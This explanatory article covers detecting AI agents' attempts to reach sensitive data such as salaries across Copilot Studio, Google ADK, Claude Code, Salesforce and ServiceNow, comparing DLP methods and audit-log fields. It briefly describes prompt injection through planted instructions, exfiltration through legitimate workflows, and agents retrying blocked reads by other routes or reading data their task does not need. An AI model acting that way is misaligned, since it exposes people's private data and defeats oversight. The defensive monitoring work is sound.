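# Detecting attempts by AI agents to reach sensitive data in cloud, SaaS and endpoint environments

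## AI agents, sensitive data and the places where agents run

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out actions towards a goal, rather than only return text. It can open a file, query a database, send an email or run a command, and it can chain these steps without a person choosing each one. Organisations run agents inside business applications that a vendor operates over the internet (software as a service, or SaaS), on cloud platforms where their own developers deploy programs, and on employees' laptops and workstations (endpoints).

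In cloud, SaaS and endpoint environments, agents work close to data that an organisation wants to restrict to a few people, such as salaries, health records and passwords. An access attempt is an agent's request to read, copy or change data, whether the system allows it or denies it. Detection means using records from agents and the systems around them to find attempts to reach sensitive data, and judging which of those attempts fell outside the agent's work. Security teams already do something similar for employees. In *AI Agent Posture Management*, Patel (2026) argues that the same methods work poorly for agents, because many never log in interactively and run continuously on standing credentials; he calls them "permanently privileged insiders". That description fits an agent that runs unattended in the background better than a coding assistant that works only while its user has a session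 open.

### The working cycle

An agent works in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps recur in most agents:

1. A request arrives from a user. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to use one function with stated inputs, for example a command that prints the contents of a file.
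3. The harness runs the tool call and collects the output.
4. The harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user in place of another tool call.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes.

The harness, or a service that the harness calls, opens files for the model, using whatever account that software holds. An access attempt is therefore visible both at the tool call and in the logs of the system that stores the data.

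The output of a tool call stays in the agent's conversation. Codex resends the conversation so far with every query, so a salary figure in one tool call's output is sent to the model with every later query until the harness condenses the conversation into a summary. If an agent has read data it did not need, any later tool call can include that data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide the cycle more finely, into eight stages. They assume that the agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to connect to tools and data sources. In their version, the model can also draw on document stores and saved memory, in a separate stage from tool calls. A monitor that recorded only tool calls would miss anything added to the prompt during that stage.

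Nobody can list an agent's accesses in advance, so the evidence has to come from the run itself. A reviewer can read an ordinary program's code to work out which data it will access. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that this fails for agents, whose sequence of tools depends on the task and on the data they encounter. They add that this flexibility is what makes agents useful, since people want an agent to try another route when the first one produces an error.

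### How an agent is built and where it runs

A low-code agent is built from ready-made parts on a vendor's platform, with little or no programming. Microsoft's Copilot Studio is one such platform. *Copilot Studio overview* describes a graphical tool for building agents without a developer. The builder states in plain language what the agent should do, then chooses its knowledge sources, its tools and the events that start it. The agent gets data from other services through prebuilt links, which Microsoft calls connectors. Microsoft's listed uses include answering questions about employees' health and vacation benefits.

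A high-code agent is one whose behaviour and connections developers write in code. Google Cloud offers its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for writing such agents, to developers who want close control over an agent's logic and tools. The same platform includes Agent Studio, where people build agents without writing code. It also lets developers configure an agent through a programming interface and have Google run it in a managed environment. High-code and no-code are best read as the ends of a range.

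How an agent is built matters for monitoring because it determines who chose the agent's connections and who can add logging to them. Developers can add logging anywhere in their own code, if they think to. People who build low-code agents depend largely on the vendor platform's logs and may not know exactly what their agents can reach. Errico and colleagues raise the same concern about MCP, warning that end users, who can use it to connect systems without an engineer, may give an agent broad access to sensitive systems without noticing.

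The terms "low-code" and "high-code" don't reliably indicate whether an agent's work takes place in SaaS or in the cloud, because one request can pass through both. Microsoft contrasts Copilot Studio, as a managed SaaS product, with Azure AI Foundry, as a code-first cloud platform for professional developers, which is fair as a description of the two products.

In a Microsoft training lab, the learner gives a Copilot Studio agent a custom connector to a service named HR Service. The service is an Azure Function, a small program that Microsoft's cloud runs on demand, written in TypeScript. (In the lab, the learner runs it on their own machine for simplicity.) The connector is just one more tool to the person configuring the agent, but the service behind it is a second environment to monitor. The SaaS platform can record that the agent called the connector, but only the function and the database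 behind it can record which rows the function then read.

Other crossings are just as easy. Microsoft's guidance on integrations lists direct web requests, reusable skills that developers write in languages such as C#, and connections to separate agents from Foundry. It also lists "computer use", in which a Copilot Studio agent operates desktop applications on a virtual machine, so a low-code agent's activity can look like that of a person at a workstation. Developers can also publish tools for agents from Azure Functions, and Microsoft's *Tutorial* on the subject describes two ways to do it. The account in use may also change at the crossing. Under a Microsoft post about linking Copilot Studio to a coded agent through a function, one reader reported that the function called the second agent using its own account, not that of the person who had made the request. This is a single user's report,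 but the same problem recurs wherever someone tries to trace an access to a person.

The separation holds for coding agents too. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, its coding agent Claude Code has the same loop, tools and capabilities wherever the code executes. A monitor therefore has to establish how any agent was built and, separately, where each of its steps runs.

### One set of salaries, three agents

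A hypothetical company has three copies of its salary data. A different agent can reach each copy, but none of the agents needs the data for its work.

| Copy of the salary data | Agent that can reach it | The agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet in SharePoint, with a sensitivity label | Low-code HR assistant in Copilot Studio | Answer staff questions about leave and benefits |
| Table in BigQuery | High-code reporting agent on Google Cloud, written with ADK | Count staff by department each month |
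| CSV file on a payroll analyst's laptop | Coding agent, such as Claude Code | Repair a script that formats dates |

SharePoint is Microsoft's service for sharing documents. A sensitivity label is a tag that marks how confidential a file is. The builder of the HR assistant connected it to the HR team's whole SharePoint site because the leave policies are there, but the site also contains the salary spreadsheet.

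BigQuery is Google's data warehouse, a database for analysis. Developers once had to write and maintain their own tools to connect agents to it. *BigQuery meets ADK & MCP* (Deacon-Smith and Karmarkar, 2025) announced a ready-made set from Google. An administrator can give an agent its own identity and grant that identity permissions on a dataset, BigQuery's container for tables. In the invented company, the staff list and the salary table share a dataset, so granting the reporting agent read access to that dataset lets it read both.

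The CSV file is an export that the analyst left in the same folder as the script. When a user starts Claude Code in a folder, it gets access to the files there and in subfolders, to files elsewhere with the user's permission, and to any command the user could run. In manual mode, it asks the user before editing files or running shell commands, but not before reading a file in the project folder. Recent versions start most interactive sessions in an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, without asking the user. In either mode, the agent could open the export without the analyst knowing.

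### Four outcomes of an access attempt

Take the HR assistant. An attempt by this agent to read a file can end in four ways:

- The system denies it. The assistant requests the salary spreadsheet and SharePoint refuses.
- The system allows it, and the task needs it. An employee asks about parental leave and the assistant opens the leave policy.
- The system allows it, and the task does not need it. For the same question the assistant opens the salary spreadsheet along with the policy.
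- The system allows it, and exfiltration follows, meaning that the data moves to a place outside the organisation's control. The assistant reads the spreadsheet and then emails the contents to an outside address.

Denied attempts are usually the easiest to find, provided the system logs refusals. A single denial is weak evidence of misuse, since an agent that guesses at folder names will be refused sometimes during legitimate work. Errico and colleagues list retrying blocked operations by other paths among the risky behaviors of agents, so a refusal followed by a successful read of the same data elsewhere deserves more attention than a refusal alone.

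Exfiltration gives a monitor a second event to detect, the outward transfer, even when the earlier read looked ordinary. Errico and colleagues describe a version in which the agent picks up a planted instruction in one system, reads private data in another and sends it out through a third. The transfer can still be hard to detect, since exfiltration can happen through legitimate workflows, as Patel warns. For example, an assistant that sends confirmation emails all day could also send private data by email.

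When an agent reads data that it is allowed to read but doesn't need, there is no refused request or data transfer to detect. If the HR assistant opens the salary spreadsheet while answering a question about parental leave, SharePoint's log entry could look the same, except for the time, as if an entitled employee had asked it to check a salary figure. Only the task differs, and the prompt that describes the task is often recorded in a different system from the read. A permission check establishes whether the agent may open the spreadsheet, but not whether the task called for it. Errico and colleagues make a related point about agents that cause harm inadvertently, which follow the available policies and still disclose data while the underlying system is "working as designed".

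Patel recommends that security teams compare the data an agent can access with the data it uses. This comparison is worth making, and it would expose an HR assistant that has access to a whole site but reads only five files. It would not catch an agent reading data its task didn't require, because that read counts as use. To catch such reads, a monitor needs some estimate of what the task required.

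Such an estimate is hard to make fairly. Anthropic says Claude Code normally searches for relevant files and reads several for context before it changes anything. An agent often cannot tell that a file is irrelevant until it opens it, so a monitor that flagged every unnecessary read would flag much ordinary work. It is more reasonable to judge a read by what was apparent before the agent opened the file. For example, an agent whose job is to repair date formats should be able to infer that it doesn't need a file with "salaries" in its name. An agent may also need only part of an object. If the company kept pay as a column in the staff list, the reporting agent would need the rest of the table but not that column. Some cases will remain debatable even when the whole conversation is available.

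The unneeded read matters even if no data leaves the company that day. The figures are now in the agent's conversation, and the agent could later include them in an answer to an employee who isn't allowed to see them, or send them outside the company in a tool call.

### Why agents reach data they do not need

The simplest cause is excessive permissions, where somebody grants an agent more access than its task requires, as with the shared BigQuery dataset. Errico and colleagues observe that MCP tools often have more authority than they need. Another cause is misuse by the user, as when an employee asks the HR assistant what a colleague earns. In prompt injection, text planted in material the agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a product-review page with a hidden instruction to make a payment. Model error occurs when the model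 misjudges the task without outside prompting, for instance when it exposes passwords while tracking down a fault. With stolen credentials, an intruder uses the agent's key or token to read data in the agent's name, and the model may not be involved.

These causes overlap. Excessive permissions don't cause an access by themselves, but they increase the data that a mistaken model, a curious employee or an intruder can reach. Investigators can rarely tell the cause from the access alone, since the same read of the salary spreadsheet could follow from an employee's question, a planted instruction or a model's bad guess. The evidence is in earlier steps of the agent's cycle. To find injected instructions, Zhang and colleagues propose examining the text of the user's prompt and the documents that the agent retrieved, including where each document came from and how recently it changed. A log of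 file accesses may not include any of this information.

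## How a monitor knows which data are sensitive

A log of file accesses usually records which files an agent opened, but not always how confidential they are. Organisations therefore try to determine this in advance. They list their data stores, such as SharePoint sites, databases and laptops, and use software to scan each one and classify its contents, for instance as salaries or passwords. The software or a person then attaches a sensitivity label to the file, or a tag to the database table or column. When an agent later requests the resource, the monitor looks up its label or tag.

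A mistake early in this sequence affects every later step. In the hypothetical company with three copies of its salary data, the inventory might omit the payroll analyst's laptop, so no scanner reads the CSV export. A scanner might read the BigQuery table but fail to recognise a column named "comp_amt" as pay. Somebody might paste salaries into an unlabelled spreadsheet the day after a scan. In each case the lookup finds no label, and a monitor that treats unlabelled data as harmless will ignore the access.

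### Patterns and checksums

The simplest way to classify text is to search for a pattern, such as the 3-2-4 digit grouping of a US Social Security number. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive data in use or in transit, and raise an alert or block it. According to a SANS Technology Institute paper (Davis, 2026), most detection in commercial DLP products still relies on patterns or keywords, although the products also use machine learning.

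Harmless numbers often have the same format as sensitive ones. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits, and so do some companies' order numbers. A checksum, which is an arithmetic test that genuine numbers pass, removes many of these false matches. Payment cards use the Luhn checksum. The scanner doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives a total of 30 and passes. If the last digit is 2 instead, the total is 31 and the number fails.

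For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the Luhn checksum a multiple of 10. One in ten random 16-digit numbers therefore passes, and a table of 1,000 order numbers of that length yields about 100 false matches. If the table also contains 20 real card numbers, the scanner reports about 120 matches. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 17%, while its recall, the share of real cases that raise an alert, is 100%. Scanners can improve precision by also checking the opening digits that card issuers use, or by requiring a word such as "card" nearby.

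A detector's high confidence score doesn't guarantee that a match is sensitive. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on protecting personal details in agents' payments, Microsoft's open-source detector Presidio scores a pattern match at 0.85 or 1.0, depending on checksum validation. These scores are fixed weights, not probabilities, so an order number that happens to pass the checksum can score as highly as a real card number. Context does more to rule out false matches. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio often mistook mathematical notation for personal identifiers. Language models given each message's mathematical context cut these false positives by up to 90%, with similar recall.

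Patterns also miss real cases. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, ran four detectors on the text of 1,773 scanned documents from tobacco-litigation archives. Presidio flagged 97% of the documents that contained a Social Security number, Google's DLP service 93%, Amazon Comprehend 77% and Microsoft Azure's language service 70%. A detector that requires a keyword such as "SSN" close to the number will miss numbers labelled only by a column heading far above them, as in most payroll tables. Seven of the eleven types of personal data that the study recorded, including health status and home address, had no support in any of the four detectors. The documents date from roughly the 1950s to 2006, so the exact rates may not hold for modern spreadsheets. On *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for detecting personal information, Presidio found only 2% of partially disclosed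 details and 7% of obfuscated ones.

Much confidential material has no fixed format for a pattern to match. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested a set of 48 patterns, including the Luhn check for card numbers, on 1,000 synthetic documents. The patterns correctly classified 84% of the documents with passwords or keys, but none of the confidential or medical ones. Salaries are also hard to detect with patterns, because a number like 94,000 could be a price or a head count.

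### Exact matching and document fingerprints

Exact matching looks for the organisation's own records rather than for any data in a particular format. For example, a company exports its table of employees and salaries, and software converts each value into a hash, a short code computed from the value. To scan a document, the software hashes the words and numbers in it and compares the results with the stored hashes. A figure like 94,000 appears in many unrelated documents, so a sensible rule requires two values from the same row, such as a name and a salary. This method would mistake an order number for a payment card number only if it matched a card number on the company's list.

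Exact matching only detects a value that appears in the same form as in the table. "94,000", "94000" and "94k" produce different hashes unless the software first converts them to a common format. The table also lacks new employees until the next export, and it doesn't contain figures that an agent calculates, such as a department's average pay. The list of hashes also needs protection. Because there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, anyone who obtained a list of hashed Social Security numbers could hash every possibility and compare the results, unless the company had included a secret key when hashing them.

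Document fingerprints apply the same idea to running text. A hash of a whole file matches only exact copies, because changing one character changes the hash. More tolerant systems divide the text into overlapping runs of, say, five words, hash each run and store some or all of the hashes. If another document shares many of them, it is probably a copy or an excerpt. This method can still detect a copy with half its pages deleted, but not one that has been rewritten. Standard wording causes false matches, since two employment contracts from the same template share most of their text even if only one contains anything confidential.

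### Trained classifiers and language models

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have marked as sensitive or harmless, so it doesn't need the data to have a fixed format or match a stored copy. However, it can learn to rely on classification markings instead of the content itself. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained on US diplomatic cables. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 99% accuracy on the raw cables, many of which contained leftover markings such as "(S)" for secret at the start of a paragraph. Its accuracy was 86% on a cleaned set of 16,000 cables. BERT, an early language model, reached 89% but missed about 13% of the sensitive cables.

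Diplomatic cables are very different from payroll files, so these figures don't predict a company's results. But a company's classifier could easily fail in the same way. If most of the sensitive files in its training set have "Confidential" in the footer, the classifier may do well in testing and then miss a CSV export with no footer. Performance can also change from one department to another. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), a study of classifiers for privileged government deliberations, reports that results fluctuate when the training documents come from a different records custodian or reviewer.

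Large language models can follow a written definition of what is sensitive and take the surrounding text into account. On the same 1,000 documents on which the patterns did poorly, Dobrovolskyi's tool, a 27-billion-parameter open model with extra training for this task, averaged 95.5% precision and 93.9% recall across categories. General-purpose models without that training wrongly flagged between 22% (Claude Opus 4) and 63% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the safe documents. Newer models have since replaced both. More than half of the tool's training data was synthetic, which may have helped it on this test, which was also synthetic. It still reached 93.8% accuracy on 500 documents from public datasets, though its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 was 7 points there, down from 15 on the synthetic test. The tool took about 4.4 seconds per document, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the patterns, so it is better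 suited to an overnight scan than to checking every file an agent opens.

*Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) provides a fairer comparison for databases. It tests commercial and open-source tools on 66 anonymised tables from GitTables, a collection of real-world tables, with each of the 2,061 columns labelled by hand as sensitive or not. The tools treat every column of a personal type, such as an address, as sensitive. They therefore flag an address column in a staff list correctly, but also flag a harmless one in a list of branch offices.

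Their method therefore uses a language model twice. The model first identifies the column's data type from its name and five values. If the type is personal, the model then uses the table's headers and five sample rows to rate how sensitive the column is in that context.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Google DLP | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Presidio | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 14B, type only | 0.57 | 0.97 |
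| Qwen3 14B, type and table context | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini, type and table context | 0.94 | 0.63 |

For Qwen3 14B, an open model small enough to run locally, the table context removed many false alarms with little loss of recall. GPT-4o-mini was rarely wrong when it flagged a column, but it missed more than a third of the sensitive ones. The Qwen result seems more useful for detecting access attempts, because every later lookup will miss a column that was never tagged. Most of the models did badly on generic identifiers, which they labelled correctly but rated harmless. Telkamp and Hulsebos defined sensitivity by whether a column could identify a person, so the results may not apply to pay data, which is confidential for a different reason.

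### Looking up a label or inspecting the content

When an agent accesses a resource, a monitor can apply this work by looking up the resource's existing label or by running a classifier on the content that the tool call returns.

Looking up a resource's label is fast because it requires only the resource's identity. Unlike content classification, it also works on denied attempts. If SharePoint refuses the HR assistant's request for the salary spreadsheet, it returns no content for a classifier to examine. As long as the log of the refusal identifies the file, the label still shows that the assistant tried to open confidential pay data. Without a label, the refusal looks much like one for a harmless file, unless the file's name reveals that it is sensitive.

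Content inspection can find sensitive data that nobody has labelled, such as the CSV file on the analyst's laptop. CSV is plain text with no field for a label, so an export from a labelled spreadsheet doesn't carry the label. Inspection also shows more accurately what the agent received. A monitor relying on a tag on the whole BigQuery table would flag the reporting agent for a query that returned only the number of rows, whereas a classifier would find no salaries in the result. However, inspection requires the monitor to read the salaries too, and any content it stores is another copy to protect.

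Checking file labels and searching content work best together. Microsoft's Purview, a suite of data governance tools, records in its audit log the labels of files that an agent accessed. Microsoft also lets customers search prompts and responses with patterns and trainable classifiers.

### What happens to a label when an agent reuses the data

Agents copy, combine and summarise what they read, so a label on the source stays useful only if it follows the data. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft supports sensitivity labels when the knowledge source is SharePoint, including OneDrive file storage. It also supports them for Dataverse, its database for business applications, if the customer has set up automatic labelling. Microsoft does not list custom connectors as supported, so salary data that arrives through a custom connector to a company's own HR service may not carry a label.

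Where labels work, the agent displays the label of each item that it lists or cites. If a chat uses several items, the latest response shows the label with the highest priority, a number that administrators assign. For example, if the HR assistant draws on a leave policy labelled "General" and a salary spreadsheet labelled "Highly Confidential", the response shows "Highly Confidential", assuming that administrators ranked it higher. New Word and PowerPoint content also inherits the highest-priority label. Under Microsoft's rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Office applications, the user can replace an inherited label, or remove it if the organisation doesn't make labels mandatory.

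Giving a new document the highest label among its sources will sometimes restrict a document that contains nothing secret. It can also understate the sensitivity of combined data. For example, one file might list employees by pay grade, and another the salary for each grade. If both are labelled "General", a document that joins them is also labelled "General", although it gives everyone's salary. The inheritance rules for Word and PowerPoint also don't cover text that the assistant sends to another service through a connector. Unless the monitor tracks the label through the agent's later steps, it has to recognise the data from the content alone.

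A summary can make sensitive data very hard to recognise. Suppose the payroll file contains the row "Okafor, Dana, payroll manager, 94,000", and the company has fingerprinted the file in runs of five words. An agent summarises it: "Dana Okafor is the best-paid manager in the payroll team, on just under 95 thousand." The sentence shares no run of five words with the file, so the fingerprint finds nothing. Exact matching finds the name but not the salary, and no pattern applies. The reader still learns her pay to within about a thousand. *Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025) claims that DLP tools detected none of this kind of exposure in production traffic, but the logs it presents cover source-code uploads, not summaries. It is an informational Internet-Draft (a working document, not a standard) edited by an employee of the security vendor Zscaler.

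Matching shorter runs of words would not make the fingerprint reliable. Matching the single words "Dana", "Okafor" and "payroll" would catch the sentence, but it would also catch any ordinary email about her. A language model could recognise the sentence as a statement of a named person's pay, though such models make errors. A log entry showing that the agent had opened the labelled salary spreadsheet a moment earlier would help confirm it.

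## Records left by agents in SaaS applications

A SaaS application's audit log records who did what to which resource, and when. The vendor writes this log, and customers can't add fields to it. If the HR assistant opens the labelled salary spreadsheet in SharePoint, the security team can learn of it only from the fields Microsoft provides, and in some cases only if the company has the right licence.

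Microsoft keeps records of agent activity in Purview, its governance suite. Once a company has turned on auditing, Purview logs employees' interactions with Microsoft's Copilot assistants and with agents built in Copilot Studio, without further setup. Each record typically covers a prompt and its response or responses, so one record can represent many tool calls.

### One Copilot interaction, field by field

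Suppose Sam Reed, who works in HR and may open anything on the HR team's SharePoint site, asks the HR assistant about parental leave. The assistant opens the leave policy and also the salary spreadsheet. An administrator then adds a policy that blocks the assistant from files labelled "Highly Confidential". Sam asks again the next day, and this time the read of the spreadsheet fails. Simplified records of the two attempts might look like this, with invented values and the field names that Microsoft documents:

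| Field | Allowed read | Denied read |
|---|---|---|
| CreationTime | 5 October 2026, 09:14 | 6 October 2026, 10:02 |
| UserId | sam.reed | sam.reed |
| AgentId | CopilotStudio.CustomEngine.5b1f… | CopilotStudio.CustomEngine.5b1f… |
| AppIdentity | Copilot.Studio.c90d… | Copilot.Studio.c90d… |
| AccessedResources: Name | Salaries 2026.xlsx | Salaries 2026.xlsx |
| AccessedResources: SensitivityLabelId | 7c2e… | 7c2e… |
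| AccessedResources: Action | Read | Read |
| AccessedResources: Status | Success | Failure |
| AccessedResources: PolicyDetails | (empty) | Policy "Block payroll files" |
| AccessedResources: XPIADetected | False | False |

AgentId identifies the HR assistant, and its prefix marks it as a Copilot Studio agent. AppIdentity identifies the application Sam was using, which can be a custom agent or another application, such as Copilot in Power BI. AccessedResources has one entry for each file, email or other resource that the agent accessed, though the table omits the entry for the leave policy. Each entry also includes the file's address and a unique identifier. SensitivityLabelId is a code, so a monitor needs the company's list of labels to translate 7c2e… into "Highly Confidential".

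The denied attempt is easy to find, because Status shows the failure and PolicyDetails identifies the policy that caused it. In the allowed record, both fields look the same as they would for a harmless file. Only the combination of AgentId and SensitivityLabelId reveals the problem, since an assistant that answers questions about leave has no reason to read a file with that label.

The "XPIA" in XPIADetected stands for "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's term for prompt injection through a file, email or other resource. The flag is set on the resource where Microsoft's software detected the attack. If the software detected a planted instruction to fetch salaries in the leave policy, the leave policy's entry would show "True", but the spreadsheet's entry could still show "False". A monitor should therefore check the flag on every resource in the record, not just the confidential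 one.

PolicyDetails covers only refusals that come from a policy. If Sam had no permission to open the spreadsheet, the assistant should not be able to read it either, but it is unclear from Microsoft's description of the fields whether the list would include the file with a failed status. A team that wants to count such refusals can test this with a file the user has no permission to open.

Testing is also sensible because the record has changed. An earlier version of the same Microsoft documentation had neither Status nor XPIADetected, and it described PolicyDetails more loosely, as applying when Copilot "referred to a policy". The schema in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* has none of these three fields and no AgentId, so a detection rule written from it could not distinguish a denied read from an allowed one.

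One of the complete sample records in the overview comes from an administrator who used Copilot in Word while a document about elephants was open. The record's AccessedResources list is empty. The document appears only under Contexts, which describes where the user was at the time and has no place for a sensitivity label. A monitor that reads only AccessedResources could therefore miss a confidential file that an employee already had open, although the sample dates from December 2023 and current records may differ.

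### Three record types and what they cost

Purview sorts interactions with AI applications into three main record types:

- CopilotInteraction covers Copilot applications that Microsoft developed.
- ConnectedAIAppInteraction covers custom-built Copilots and other vendors' AI applications that the organisation has deployed and registered.
- AIAppInteraction covers other vendors' AI applications that the organisation has not deployed, such as a public chatbot that an employee opens in a browser.

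By these definitions, the HR assistant seems to belong to the second type because it is a custom-built Copilot. But Microsoft's example of a Copilot Studio application in Teams has the type CopilotInteraction, so a search for the assistant's activity should include both types.

Microsoft's standard audit service includes records for all Microsoft applications and for custom applications built in Copilot Studio or Azure AI Studio. Microsoft charges per record for AIAppInteraction and for some ConnectedAIAppInteraction scenarios, and Purview doesn't log those interactions unless an administrator turns on pay-as-you-go billing. A company could therefore have complete records for its HR assistant but none for an outside chatbot, even if employees paste the same salary data into it.

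Purview keeps the pay-as-you-go records for 180 days. For users with an E5 licence (Microsoft's top enterprise tier) or an equivalent add-on, Microsoft keeps audit records from SharePoint, OneDrive, Exchange and its identity service Entra for one year. It keeps all other audit records, including Copilot's, for 180 days unless the customer sets a different period. An investigator who looks into the salary spreadsheet eight months later may find SharePoint's entries for the file but not the Copilot record that identifies the agent.

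### What the Purview record leaves out

The most serious omission from the audit record is the text of the conversation. The record contains identifiers for the thread and each message, but not what Sam asked or what the assistant answered. Without the question, an investigator can't tell why the assistant opened the spreadsheet.

Copilot Studio stores the transcript separately. According to Microsoft, another Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI, "attempts to retrieve" the text of a logged event and links to the resources involved. This can fail if, for instance, the company keeps Copilot conversations for zero days, as some companies will for privacy reasons. Microsoft notes that the investigator also needs permission to view the text.

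The documented fields include one timestamp for the whole record, but none for individual resources. If the assistant opened the leave policy and the salary spreadsheet while answering one prompt, the record doesn't show which it opened first. The order matters when the policy contains a planted instruction, because that instruction can't explain why the assistant opened the spreadsheet if it did so before reading the policy.

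The record also says little about data outside Microsoft 365. A field called AISystemPlugin lists the plugins or extensions that Copilot used, but has no place for the rows that a custom connector returned, which only the service behind the connector can log. (For agents in Agent 365, another Microsoft product, Microsoft lists interactions between agents and tools among those it audits.)

Some interactions leave no record. Copilot Studio excludes certain channels from logging and can record audit events only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* describes a defect, fixed in August 2025, that had left some Copilot file accesses unlogged. One action in Copilot Studio can also produce several logged events, so a team that counts records may overestimate how often the assistant reads salary files.

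According to Microsoft, to filter Purview portal search results by the contents of AccessedResources, investigators have to export the results and filter them offline. This works for an investigation but not for continuous monitoring. Developers can instead collect the records through Microsoft's Office 365 Management API and apply their own rules.

Copilot Studio also logs changes to the agents themselves, including the creation or update of an agent's components, changes to its authentication settings, and the sharing of an agent with more users. These entries can explain an access that looks odd on its own. If the HR assistant first accessed the salary spreadsheet on Monday, and its builder had updated the assistant that morning, an investigator could start with that update.

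### Agentforce and ServiceNow

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's Salesforce data. Its tracing divides a session into interactions, and each interaction into steps, such as the user's input, a call to the language model or an action. Salesforce's *AI Agent Interaction Step DMO* documents the data model object (DMO), roughly a database table, that stores the steps. Each row has the step's name, input, output, start and end times, any error message, and a link to the previous step.

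An investigator therefore gets the order of events and much of the text, which Microsoft's audit record lacks. But the table has no dedicated field for the customer or employee record that the agent read. A monitor has to search the input and output for the record's identifier, which may appear there in whatever form the action used. The output may also contain the salary itself, so the trace needs protection too.

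According to *Agent Platform Tracing* (Scott, 2026), Agentforce can also store each action as a tree of the model calls, flows and Apex code that ran. Flows are automations that people can build without programming, and Apex is Salesforce's programming language, so one trace can cover both low-code parts and written code. Scott presents the feature as a way to debug problems such as a slow model call or a flow that misfired. It could also help a security team if the tree includes the flow or code that fetched a record.

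The user is easy to identify in Salesforce's records. *AI Agent Session DMO* links each session to its owner, and *AI Agent Interaction DMO* has a field for the participant who started it. *UiAgentInteractionEventLog* provides a unique identifier for the agent, but covers only events in the Agentforce panel on the user's screen. The step table can include a subagent's name, though in some scenarios the field contains "NOT_SET".

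A refusal could appear as an error message in the step table or in a newer log of session events. Salesforce's *Ai Agent Session Log DMO* gives each event a severity and a category, such as "Auth" or "Guardrail", and links an error to its immediate and root causes, even across sessions. This structure is better for following a failure through several agents than anything in the Purview record. However, the table has no simple field for "access denied", so a team would have to find out which codes Agentforce produces when it denies access to a record and base its rules on those.

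Salesforce stores session traces in Data 360, its data platform. *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a beta feature for sending them to outside monitoring tools. Salesforce keeps its more general event log files for one year by default for customers with a paid monitoring add-on, but warns that they are not durable enough to serve as a system of record for user activity.

ServiceNow's platform handles requests to departments such as IT and HR, and its agents leave records in several tables. ServiceNow lists separate tables for execution plans, the tasks in each plan, the tools the agent ran, and messages to and from users. Records of tool use expire after 13 months. An execution plan has fields for the agent, its objective and a related task record. A monitor can start from the objective when judging which data the agent needed.

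The related record is normally the request the agent is working on, not a list of everything it read. It may also be missing. In a ServiceNow community post, *Execution Plan for AI Agent is not included the related record*, one user reported that the field stayed empty when people started the agent from the assistant panel but filled in correctly when a new record triggered the agent.

A ServiceNow administrator can use a separate feature to log reads of particular data. According to ServiceNow's *Access observer*, updated in September 2026, the administrator chooses a table, a column and a period, and the feature logs each access to that column. If the company kept pay in ServiceNow, the administrator could choose the salary column. According to ServiceNow's *Review Access Observer logs*, each entry identifies the user, the user's roles, the session and the software that made the access.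 The entry has no field for the row, so it would show that somebody read salaries but not whose. It also has no field for whether the access succeeded. The feature doesn't log access to columns that nobody chose beforehand.

The user in such a log entry may not be a person. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains that an agent runs by default with the permissions of whoever invoked it, but can instead run as an "AI user" with its own roles. The log would then presumably show the AI user, and an investigator would have to use the session or the messages to find the person who invoked the agent.

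| Does the log identify… | Microsoft Purview | Salesforce Agentforce | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent? | Yes | Yes, for events in the panel; the step table can name a subagent | Yes, in the execution plan |
| the user? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it may be an AI user |
| the record read? | Yes for files, with their labels | No dedicated field; perhaps in the input or output text | Only the column, if an administrator chose it |
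| a refusal? | Yes for policy blocks | Perhaps, as an error message or log event | No field in Access Observer |

The Purview record is the most convenient of the three for detecting reads of confidential files because it includes the agent, the file and the label. Agentforce records in more detail how the agent reached the data. Each advantage applies only to that vendor's own data, so a company that uses all three products needs separate rules for each.

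### Outside AI tools that read SharePoint

Employees also connect AI tools from other vendors to SharePoint. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* explains that most of these connectors use delegated access, in which an agent uses the permissions of the person it acts for. The employee signs in and consents to the tool's access, and the tool receives an access token that represents both the employee and the tool. It then uses the token to request files that the employee is allowed to open.

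Because the token identifies both the employee and the application, Microsoft has the information it needs to attribute a read to them. It does not have the employee's question or the tool's answer, which stay with the tool's vendor. Purview's record type for outside applications may not capture these either, because Microsoft describes auditing those applications through browser or network controls. When an outside tool's servers fetch a file directly from SharePoint, the file doesn't pass through the employee's browser.

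An application's identity doesn't always show that an agent made a request. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, web requests from all ServiceNow instances carry the same identifying string, so other systems can't use it to distinguish requests made by ServiceNow's agents.

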